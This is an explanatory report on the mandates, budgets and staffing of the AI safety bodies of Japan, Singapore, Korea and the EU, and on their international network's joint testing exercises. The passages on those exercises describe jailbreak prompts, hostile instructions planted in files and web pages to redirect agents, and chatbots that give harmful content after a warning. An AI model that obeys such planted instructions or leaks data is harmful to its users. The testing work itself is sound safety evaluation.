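# What AI safety institutes are mandated to do: Japan, Singapore, Korea, the EU AI Office and their international network

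## What are AI safety institutes, and what did they agree to do together?

AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that study, test or give guidance on the risks of advanced AI, from deepfakes to AI-assisted bioterrorism. Most cannot order an AI company to do anything. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union each have one, and each has a different mandate, meaning the tasks given to it in a law, a cabinet decision, a founding notice or an official statement of its role.

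The British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They wanted the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge models themselves, TIME reported. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024, and Korea announced its plans that May. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces this sequence. Even the more established institutes had only 20 to 30 staff in late 2024, and budgets were around $10 million a year, except for Britain's, which was about £50 million. Japan's institute is part of a government IT agency, Korea's is in a state laboratory and Singapore's is in a university research centre. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission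 and also supervises AI companies under the EU's AI Act.

The plan to link the institutes dates from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024, where ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories praised the new institutes for their work on "research, testing, and/or developing guidance" and declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network. They made no binding commitments, but listed steps that this "may include": sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging tests and datasets. The network's first members did not include two of the signatories, Germany and Italy, but did include Kenya, which had not signed.

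### Five functions, and two kinds of research

From the institutes' public statements Allen and Adamson drew up a list of nine functions, among them testing AI systems, publishing guidelines and forming consortia of experts. Most members planned to do the first seven. Only the EU AI Office had the job of investigating breaches of domestic rules. The list has no line for paying outsiders to do research, which makes it awkward for tracing where a government's research effort goes. Five broader functions serve better:

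- Doing research: the body's own staff run studies and publish new findings or methods.
- Funding research: the body pays universities, companies or other laboratories to run the studies.
- Evaluating models: staff test an AI model or system to find out what it can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold.
- Standards work: staff write guides and technical standards, or build schemes for certifying that a system meets them.
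- Enforcing rules: officials can investigate a company and penalise it for breaking the law.

These bodies use "research" for both evaluation science, which studies how to test AI well, and alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend.

Evaluation scientists and alignment researchers can work on the same flaw in different ways. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots often opened an answer with a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway. A second AI model, used to grade the answers, often passed them because of the warning. An evaluation scientist would reword the grader's instructions, compare its marks with those of human readers, and see whether the errors fall. This tells us more about the chatbot but doesn't change how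 it behaves. An alignment researcher would look for a way to train the chatbot to stop supplying harmful information after a warning.

Allen and Adamson make a similar distinction for CSIS. They place "specification", which means designing a model that produces the results its designers intended, under technical safety. They place evaluating models under "process-based safety", alongside documentation and monitoring. The two kinds of work depend on each other (for example, nobody can show that a training method helped without a decent test), but a government can fund a great deal of one without funding the other.

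### The mission statement and the money

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their *Mission statement* (2024), issued on 21 November, sets four priorities: to pursue research on AI safety, develop best practices for testing, work out common guidance on questions such as how to interpret test results, and include countries at all stages of development by sharing information with them.

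The agreement is worded tentatively throughout. The Network is "intended to be a forum". Its members "aim to facilitate" a common technical understanding and "intend to encourage" a shared approach to safety. They introduce their promises with "we plan" and add qualifiers such as "as appropriate". A member could therefore run no studies and share no results without breaking a commitment. The members also did not create a common research fund.

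At the launch, separate funders pledged money for one subject, synthetic content, meaning images, audio, video and text made by AI. In a joint research agenda, members had called for work on how robust existing methods of marking and tracing such content are, on new methods, and on safeguards that stop models from producing harmful material such as child sexual abuse images. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), home of the American institute, listed the pledges in its 2024 fact sheet on the launch.

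| Funder | Pledge (US dollars) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million | One fiscal year; covers safe and responsible AI in partner countries generally, with synthetic content as one part |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship in line with the agenda |
| Korea, through its institute's programme | $1.8 million a year | Four years, $7.2 million in all |
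| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42 million a year | No end date given |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million | Safeguards in the design, use and evaluation of models |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25 million | For 2025 |

The headline figure was "more than $11 million". The pledges add up to $11.27 million counting one year of the Korean and Australian money, or about $16.7 million counting all four Korean years. Governments pledged about $7 million of the smaller total. Korea has a pledge on the list, but Japan, Singapore and the EU do not. The largest single-year pledge, from the United States, was only partly for synthetic content, so the total pledged for that agenda was lower than the headline figure.

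### Three joint tests

The members have worked together most on testing. In a joint testing exercise, several of them test the same models and compare methods. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first one, a pilot completed before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its command of several languages, and on "closed-domain" hallucination, where a model makes things up when it should stick to a given text. NIST reported that small differences in how teams set up a test can change the result.

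Singapore's institute led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The full report first came out in June 2025. The test set had 699 English prompts from three public datasets, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). The institutes translated all or part of the set into nine languages, including Mandarin, French, Telugu and Kiswahili, which produced over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute ran them on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model graded the answers, and human annotators at the institutes checked its grades.

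Human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's; Vij and colleagues did not name the models. Other languages mostly scored a little below English, within about 10 to 15 percent. The models did worst on jailbreaking, where only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, English surprisingly did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other. Each language was tested in a single run with few annotators, so a gap of a few points between two languages means little.

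The findings about the test itself are more useful. The AI grader's judgments differed from the humans' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Translation also caused problems. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt couldn't test for infringement there.

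The third exercise, from July 2025, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages and 132 simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page where the testers had planted a hostile instruction. A third group contained a trap, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password.

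The stronger of the two agents passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. The weaker one averaged 23%. These rates are far below those in the chatbot exercise, though the models and tasks were different. They are also hard to interpret as measures of safety, because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to use the tools. Canada's annotators found that incompetence could also raise the score. Both agents, one especially, resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, which the annotators attributed to the agents being too inept in Farsi to carry the instructions out. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. The AI graders were also less reliable on these tasks, with one disagreeing with the humans on 15% to 36% of them and the other on 23% to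 41%.

Britain's institute led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with Australia and the EU AI Office, which publicised its role in the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The strand was almost entirely about evaluation methods. The testers gave two models hacking puzzles from two public collections, 40 from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score. These included the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the token limit, which caps how much text the model may process before the attempt ends.

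Most settings hardly mattered. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million brought almost no extra successes, even for Model E, which had run out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty. Higher temperature did hurt one model, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which, naming Model E in their statistical analysis and Model F in their closing recommendations. The data point to Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and the highest temperature.

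They also found that some of the tests were broken. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one puzzle referred the agent to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file's real name was "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed because of this error. From the scores alone, those failures would have looked like poor hacking skills.

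The American institute does not appear among the participants in the second and third exercises, although the cyber testers used its version of Cybench.

### From safety institutes to measurement

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States had been the first chair, and Britain now became "Network Coordinator". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. By then the British and American governments had removed "safety" from their institutes' names. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American aims in the Network are to promote innovation,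 "reflect American values" and "counter authoritarian influence".

The Network's stated research priority narrowed along with its name, but its work changed less in practice. The launch agenda covered synthetic content, testing, and risk assessment, on which members had issued a joint statement. The Network's 2026 documents cover only evaluation, which was already the centre of the joint work. All three joint exercises had studied testing methods. In her speech at the San Francisco launch, which the US Department of Commerce published, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called for advancing "the science of AI safety – testing and evaluation", as if safety science and evaluation were the same thing. Synthetic content was the main topic to disappear from the agenda. No joint project had taken up alignment research.

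The first of the 2026 documents, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), appeared in February. It lists eight points of agreement, most of them good laboratory practice. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, read transcripts to catch faults, report uncertainty, and test in more than one language. Several of these points match lessons from the joint exercises. The document also lists five open questions. A fairly basic one is whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. The others are what to test first when money is short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

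Members then addressed some of the questions in a series of separate papers. Singapore's institute wrote on testing whole systems, France's on priorities and Canada's on what to disclose. The EU AI Office's safety unit also contributed to the series, according to the Canadian paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), published by Canada's industry department, ISED.

In July 2026 the Network met again, in Seoul, and completed its first best-practice guide, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers choosing an existing test, getting a model's best performance, running the test and debugging it. The members advise checking automatic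 grading against human judgement on a representative sample, as the two multilingual exercises would suggest.

The guide covers only automated tests, largely of what a model *can* do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, propensity evaluations, and the interpretation of results. Of the omitted tests, propensity evaluations are the closest to alignment research because they measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when it could do otherwise. The members wrote that they may cover the missing areas in later publications, and in Seoul they chose agents as a particular focus for the next round.

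## Do the Singaporean and Korean institutes do research?

Singapore's and Korea's institutes both do research, but their own staff mostly study how to test AI. Each is part of a larger research organisation, Singapore's at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) and Korea's in ETRI, a state laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. Researchers connected to the institutes do some work on making models safer. This work is easier to find in Singapore, where the institute's host centre funds studies at universities and public laboratories.

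### Singapore: one agency for policy, one centre for technical work

Two bodies run Singapore's institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that develops and regulates the country's digital sector, has overall responsibility. It writes baseline policy and represents the institute abroad. It relies on the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) for the technical work, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. IMDA also helps to fund the DTC.

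The DTC is older than the institute. It started in 2022 as a national centre for "trust technologies", a broad category that IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* illustrates with two examples: methods that protect privacy when organisations share data, and ways to judge whether an AI system is trustworthy. In 2024 Singapore made this centre its AI safety institute instead of creating a new body. The new role came with four areas of work:

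- testing and evaluation methods for AI models
- safe model design, development and deployment
- content assurance, which means reducing the risks of AI-generated content
- governance and policy

IMDA calls these "research areas", while the Digital Trust Centre's *About us* calls them "initial areas of interest", which is a weaker commitment. Safe model design is the closest to alignment research, because it concerns how developers build a model as well as how they check it afterwards. But IMDA's wording refers to "practices throughout the AI lifecycle", which a body could cover by writing guidance for developers without running any experiments.

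The institute now describes its job more narrowly. It "will drive Singapore's AI evaluation and testing work", and it lists technical testing first among its activities, followed by studies of AI's effects on society, such as emotional dependency on chatbots and "cognitive offloading", where people leave their thinking to a machine. The list has no separate heading for safe model design. The institute thus presents its own work as evaluation science with some social science, but this doesn't prove that its mandate has changed, since the DTC still lists all four original areas.

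### What the S$50 million pays for

IMDA and the National Research Foundation, the government's main funder of science, gave the DTC S$50 million over five years from October 2022. The grant covers trust technologies in general and began more than a year before the centre became a safety institute, so it is misleading to treat it as Singapore's AI safety budget.

The DTC funds research as well as doing it. It uses the money to hold one grant competition for research at universities and public institutes and another for companies that want to adopt trust technologies, as its executive director, Lam Kwok Yan, explains in the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*. It also lends engineers to companies, runs "sandboxes" where businesses can try out new tools, and aims to train 100 research and development specialists.

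The centre lists six research projects that it considers relevant to the safety institute. NTU has three, the state research agency A*STAR has two, and the National University of Singapore (NUS) has one.

| Project | Organisation | Relevance to the institute, as the DTC labels it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable computation in the face of malicious adversaries | NTU | Enhance LLM |
| Responsible AI framework for continual fairness testing, repair and transfer | A*STAR | Red-teaming |
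| Trust verification of the knowns and unknowns in reinforcement learning | A*STAR | Address disinformation and hallucination |
| More trustworthy generative AI through robustness enhancement and hallucination reduction | NTU | Prevent harmful generation |
| Evaluating, detecting and mitigating the risks of diffusion models | NTU | Red-teaming |
| Scalable evaluation for trustworthy explainable AI | NUS | Enhance LLM |

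Some of the links to AI safety are loose. Verifiable computation is a useful way to check that another computer has done a calculation correctly, but "Enhance LLM" (large language model) doesn't explain how it relates to safety. The two NTU projects on generative AI are more clearly connected. One aims to make models more robust and less prone to making things up. The other aims to measure and reduce the risks of diffusion models, which many image generators use.

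The DTC's list of six research topics also goes beyond testing, though none is explicitly about alignment. One topic, preventing harmful content, includes filtering, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and machine unlearning (removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model). Another is using one language model to attack a second to make the second more robust. Two topics cover ways to tell who or what made a piece of content, such as watermarks, and one covers automated safety tests. The remaining topic is giving language models specialist knowledge of a field, which is ordinary product development.

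Singapore has larger funds for AI research that are separate from the DTC's grant. In January 2026 the government announced a plan to spend over S$1 billion on AI research, and AI Singapore, a national programme, has a joint grant call whose themes include alignment and safety.

Some of the best-known Singaporean safety tools also come from outside the DTC. IMDA's BizTech Group developed Project Moonshot, free software that combines standard tests with automated red-teaming. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* describes a trial with Amazon Web Services and the Singapore University of Technology and Design that used Moonshot to test an AI tutor. The testers found that the tutor would answer questions outside its subject, such as a science question put to a mathematics tutor. A developer could act on this result straight away, but testing a product in this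 way is engineering more than research.

### Testing across languages, and testing agents

The institute's own studies are mostly joint tests with other countries. It led the Network's two multilingual exercises, worked with Japan on translating local safety benchmarks, and worked with Canada on whether AI graders judge consistently across languages. The Canadian project follows up a weakness in AI graders that the Network exercises exposed. Research programmes normally develop by following up earlier findings in this way, so the institute can fairly call this work research.

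Lam told IMDA that to make testing more scientific, researchers need a taxonomy of AI risks and a rigorous method for each type, because no single approach fits them all. He also criticised the common practice of testing a model's language skills and cultural sense at the same time. If the model gives an offensive answer in Malay, say, the tester can't tell whether it misunderstood the language or the culture. Lam proposes testing cultural acceptability first in a language the testers know well, and other languages afterwards. Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs the AI institute at NUS, regards the shortage of data as the bigger obstacle. Test sets that simulate attacks or cover several cultures take a long time to build.

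The Singaporean and Korean institutes jointly tested whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. Routine tasks are worth testing because an agent can do damage there without a malicious user, as with the password among the tweets in the Network's exercise. This too is evaluation science, since the institutes looked for leaks but did not train agents to avoid them.

### Korea: a research institute by law

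Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024, about a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the country's main AI law. Article 12 of the Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, gave the institute a basis in law. The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, calls the body an "AI safety research institute".

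*South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, summarises the Korean institute's legal task as "to research and analyze AI safety-related risks" and to work on cooperation. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* puts more weight on evaluation and describes a body that will "oversee safety and trust-related assessments". *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, calls for extending Article 12 to authorise the institute to test AI systems already in use, monitor failures and publish the findings. The proposal suggests that ITIF did not think the article clearly covered such work.

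The safety institute's place in the Act gives a small hint about its purpose. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's (2026) version, Article 12, which covers the institute, follows an article on an AI policy centre in the chapter on national strategy and trust. Institutes for developing AI technology appear separately, in Articles 22-2 and 22-3, alongside support for industry. Lawmakers thus grouped the safety institute with the policy bodies, even though it belongs to a laboratory.

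The Korean institute has no enforcement powers, and it can't license a model or halt its release. It supplies evidence, which companies and the government decide how to use. At the opening ceremony, its director, Kim Myung-joo, said that it would help Korean companies reduce risks that could hold them back abroad and would not act as a regulator (The Korea Times, 2024). He repeated the point in an interview with the news site ZDNet Korea, Kim Dong-won's *AI Risks Are Only Beginning* (2026).

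Korea AISI's *Organization* sets out three sections:

- AI Safety Policy and International Collaboration studies policy, works with foreign institutes and responds to national security risks.
- AI Safety Framework classifies risks, evaluates models and builds the infrastructure for testing them.
- AI Safety Research has the tasks of "planning of fundamental AI safety", "fundamental AI research" and analysing trends.

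Korea AISI's research section is the clearest sign that it aims to do more than testing. Its home page describes this work as developing new technologies to reduce risk, which could include alignment research. But the stated tasks are vague. "Planning" could mean designing a programme for other laboratories to carry out, and "fundamental AI research" need not be about safety.

When the institute launched, 24 partner companies, universities and research bodies signed an agreement to work together on safety research, policy and evaluation. They included the technology firms Naver, Kakao and KT, as well as Seoul National University, KAIST and Korea University. The director said in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* that each presented what it could contribute. The partners seem to be pooling their own resources, whereas the DTC runs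 grant competitions.

### Six technical evaluators

In September 2026, Korea's evaluation office had seven staff, six of whom tested models while the other dealt with law and norms. The six test whether models can help with hacking or give dangerous biological information, and whether prompts can bypass their safeguards. The science ministry and the institute gave the staffing figures to Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party lawmaker, and ZDNet Korea published them in Kim Dong-won's *Major Countries Step Up AI Risk Checks, but Korea Has Only Six Evaluators* (2026).

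*Finding a Policy That Is "Just Right"* (Jung Jong-oh, 2026) reports that Lee, at a parliamentary hearing in October, compared Korea's six with about 200 people in Britain. This comparison exaggerates a real gap, because the 200 are the British institute's whole staff, while the six belong to a single office and exclude everyone in policy and research. Britain's technical staff, who number more than 100, are a closer but still imperfect match.

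The institute is also short of money and computing power. Its 2026 budget was 8.9 billion won (roughly $6 million), compared with about 121.6 billion won for the British institute and 23.2 billion for the American one. It had five servers with GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and rented two of those servers from a commercial cloud. Lee's office argued that this was too little to properly test the largest models, or models with no safeguards. The director's account of newer tests for cyberattack risk supports this argument. Evaluators used to give a model separate security puzzles, but now they need to watch it find a weakness, break into a system and reach its target, and to repeat the run many times.

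The science ministry planned to spend 27.4 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, out of a total budget of about 9.4 trillion. That sum covers the whole field, not just the institute. The ministry planned to spend over 6 trillion won, 224 times as much, on AI performance and infrastructure, according to Park Jong-jin (2026), in *Safety Budget Trails Performance and Infrastructure 224-Fold*. A ratio that large leaves little doubt that the government puts performance and infrastructure ahead of safety, even allowing for chips and data centres costing far more than people. The ministry responded to criticism by promising safety measures for December 2026, according to Edaily's *"Only Pressing the AI Accelerator?"* (2026).

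Affiliation with ETRI, a research laboratory, can give the institute colleagues and equipment, but it may also be part of the reason the institute has few staff. ETRI's *Organization* lists the institute beside the departments for AI computing and telecommunications. Lee argued that the affiliation makes it harder for the institute to hire specialists and to evaluate independently. He wants parliament to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute control over its own budget and appointments.

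### What the Korean institute has produced

The Korean institute's director lists evaluation first among its achievements. The institute tested the models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products. It also helped check AI systems that Kakao and the National Assembly were about to use. He argued that Korean tests add something foreign ones can't, because the same model may be less safe in one language than in another.

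In January 2026 the US State Department held a four-day technical exchange at the Korean institute on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Korea AISI, its staff presented three main projects there: testing agents in a sealed environment, generating weapons-related test prompts automatically, and building a software platform for large-scale benchmarks and red-teaming. All three are evaluation science. The participants also discussed how to detect jailbreaks and deepfakes, which is closer to building safeguards. *First Joint Technical Meeting of the Japanese and Korean AI Safety Bodies* (Akinai Kanehiro, 2026) reports that researchers from the two institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants, and that the Korean side again presented policy research and model evaluation.

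Korea's AISI also publishes a quarterly *AI Safety Forecast Report*. Its analysts map the links between keywords in major news reports, then rank each word by the strength of its links, by whether it is linked to other well-connected words, and by how often it connects words that would otherwise be far apart. "Regulation" came first on two of these measures in the third issue, and "governance" came first on all three in the fourth, which covered February to April 2026. In the *Fourth AI Safety Forecast Report* (2026), the institute interprets this as a shift in the debate from who leads on AI safety to how to make it work. A panel of experts then used the results to sketch possible futures.

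This is research of a sort, but it studies news coverage, so a summit or a new law can push a word up the ranking even when the risks haven't changed. The institute also published a Korean edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. Its staff checked the terminology and added Korean examples from consortium members, according to Korea AISI's *Korean Version of the 2025 International AI Safety Report* (2026). This work is useful to Korean readers but didn't produce new findings.

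Some of the institute's most informative work may never be published. In its early days, the institute planned to evaluate various AI services and keep the results private, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. Companies may be more willing to cooperate if the results stay private, and publishing a model's weaknesses can help attackers. But other researchers can't check or build on results they haven't seen, which is presumably why ITIF wanted the findings made public.

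The director's plans for 2027 are mostly about testing and incidents. He has asked the government for a facility, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could test their models. He also hopes to open a website early in the year where the public can report harm from AI. Eighty volunteers began sending in examples of AI errors and risks in November 2026, and the institute plans to use the examples it can verify in its evaluations and research. He said the institute can't do every safety evaluation itself, and he wants specialist companies to take on particular fields, such as chemical weapons or addiction among teenagers.

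His biggest worry is getting access to models before their release. He told Kim Dong-won that companies don't grant access simply because the institute wants to run a test, and he thinks Korea will need both diplomacy and new rules to obtain it.

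## Are Japan's institute and the EU AI Office evaluators, standard setters or research funders?

Japan's institute mostly writes guides and helps to set standards, though the government now wants it to test the most capable models too. The EU AI Office evaluates models to enforce the law and buys some of the expertise from outside contractors. Neither is mainly a funder of safety research. In Japan, the institute's partner organisations do most of that research, and a separate funding agency provides at least some of the money.

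### Japan: research or investigation?

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 with three roles. It supports the government, acts as a national hub for companies and researchers working on AI safety, and builds consensus with its foreign counterparts. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (March 2026) lists "conducting research on AI safety" as part of its support for the government. J-AISI's English slides from July 2026 replaced this phrase with "investigating AI safety".

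The change is only in the translation. The Japanese version of the report, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), uses the word *chōsa* (調査), which means a survey or an investigation. So do its Japanese slides, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). The usual word for scientific research is *kenkyū* (研究), which J-AISI uses for joint work with its partners and for a study with Kyoto University on how law and technical standards fit together. "Investigating" is therefore the more accurate translation.

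J-AISI's investigations mostly gather and organise what others already know. For example, its staff collected known attacks on AI systems from academic papers and published them as a reference for security testers. Since 2024, they have surveyed Japanese organisations on how well AI providers explain their systems to users. They also worked with an American research firm to study how US companies, mainly in finance, combine AI governance with cybersecurity. This work is useful for writing government policy, but little of it is evaluation science and none of it is alignment research.

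### Guides, a testing tool and ISO standards

J-AISI's best-known products are two guides for companies, one on what to look for when evaluating an AI system and the other on how to carry out red-teaming. J-AISI revised both in March 2025. The evaluation guide gained material on models that handle images and sound as well as text, and the red-teaming guide gained detailed procedures and reports drawn from a trial on a prototype AI system.

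Companies still had trouble using the guides because they had to turn general advice into specific test questions and datasets. In September 2025, J-AISI therefore released a free evaluation tool, with its source code and data, that companies can use as is or adapt. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. Another J-AISI project brings Japanese developers together to build safety benchmarks for language models. Both projects help others evaluate their own systems, rather than having J-AISI test models and report the results.

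The institute plays a larger part in formal standards than its size would suggest. Its staff help run the Japanese committee that contributes to the AI work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They also chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese industrial standards in the same series as ISO's standard for managing AI, and they take part in work on ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for checking whether AI systems meet a standard. J-AISI has an industrial aim as well as a safety one, and it convened experts on certification to find "a winning scenario for Japan".

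J-AISI has also published guides on data quality, responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. With the economy ministry, it runs the study group that updates Japan's AI guidelines for business, which companies follow voluntarily. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *Post Election Japan* that J-AISI "is not a regulator and does not issue fines or approvals".

### A small institute with many partners

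Twelve ministries and agencies and five partner organisations take part in J-AISI. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by J-AISI's director decides on projects. The secretariat is in IPA, the government's IT agency. A law sets out the tasks of Korea's institute, whereas J-AISI works from directions from the Cabinet Office and the ministries.

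In March 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute had about 30 staff, including part-timers. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also the group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo. The institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" and acknowledges that its members' different rules for handling information are a drawback and that its many layers of governance make it hard to react quickly. It also struggles to recruit, because AI specialists are scarce and civil service conditions limit what it can offer them.

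### Where Japanese safety research happens

The five partners do much more technical research than J-AISI reports doing in its own documents. They are IPA itself, the industrial research institute AIST, the communications institute NICT, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and the natural sciences institute RIKEN. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists 20 of their projects.

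NII's work comes closest to making language models safer. Its researchers built AnswerCarefully, a set of 1,800 risky questions in Japanese, each with a safe answer written by a person. Some cover problems that a translated English test would probably miss, such as the "ore-ore" scam, in which a caller poses as a relative who needs money. Developers can use 1,464 of the pairs to train a model to answer more safely, and the other 336 are reserved for testing. NII also planned a guardrail, a filter that blocks dangerous prompts and answers. It is working with J-AISI on a way to have one language model attack another over several turns of conversation.

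RIKEN does more theoretical work. Its researchers have studied why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a neural network, and developed a method that uses a generative model to clean up such inputs. NICT has built a tool that turns a language model's statements into questions and checks the answers on the web. AIST concentrates on evaluation methods and guidelines, so its work is closest to J-AISI's.

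Not everything on the list is safety research. NICT's supply of Japanese text for training language models, for instance, mainly helps Japanese companies build better models. The list records what the partners were doing, but it does not show that J-AISI paid for any of it.

AIST's main safety project had a different funder, NEDO, a government agency that pays for industrial research and development. AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"* describes three strands: technology for evaluating and managing the safety of data, models and whole systems; evaluation methods for AI products used in daily life; and guidelines and international standards. AIST shared the third strand with the company Citadel AI and gave four universities, including Tokyo and Nagoya, parts of the other two. The project ran from April 2025 to March 2026, which is short for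 fundamental research. J-AISI is not among the project's listed partners.

### Japan's turn towards testing frontier models

In its first AI Basic Plan, drafted in December 2025, the Japanese government promised to roughly double J-AISI's staff of about 30 "immediately". Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that the new work would include a system for evaluating the safety of AI. The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December, but J-AISI still had about 30 staff in March 2026. According to Hogan Lovells, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has also indicated plans to expand J-AISI further, towards the size of the British institute, which has around 200 staff.

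J-AISI's plans from March 2026 also suggest that its capacity for evaluation was still limited. It wanted to "develop in-house capabilities" for evaluation, build an environment for testing other organisations' AI, and then use that environment to study how people could misuse frontier models, the most capable ones available. Although it had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, it still wrote that Japan needed "to explore cooperation" with companies on safety evaluations, as Britain and the United States were already doing.

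By July, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) had merged its six teams into three groups, for strategy, evaluation research and *anzen kenshō*, or safety verification. The English slides translate the third group's name as "Security Team", which hides the new emphasis on checking whether systems are safe.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 14 July 2026) gives J-AISI the more specific job of evaluating frontier models for dangers to national security and assessing how capable AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The government also wants a way to feed the results into ministries' rules, guidelines and operations. This could give J-AISI's tests some practical force, even though the institute cannot order a company to change its model.

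The same plan includes recruiting more people with technical expertise, but its measure on J-AISI's staffing does not repeat the target of doubling or the figure of 200. Money alone may not be enough to reach either number while civil service conditions deter specialists. The plan also leaves research funding with the ministries. The communications ministry, for example, leads support for technology that identifies AI-generated content and for "AI control functions". Even if J-AISI grows as planned, it will become more of an evaluator but not much more of a research funder.

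### The EU AI Office: testing to enforce the law

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, and the AI Act later gave the Commission legal powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The Office develops tests and benchmarks, helps decide which models pose "systemic" risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models), draws up codes of practice with outside experts, and investigates possible breaches, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

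An investigation can go through several stages:

- The Commission can ask a provider for documents and information about its model.
- If the information is not enough to judge whether the provider is following the rules, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can also appoint independent experts to do so. The provider may have to give access through an interface or even hand over source code.
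- The Commission can then ask the provider to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

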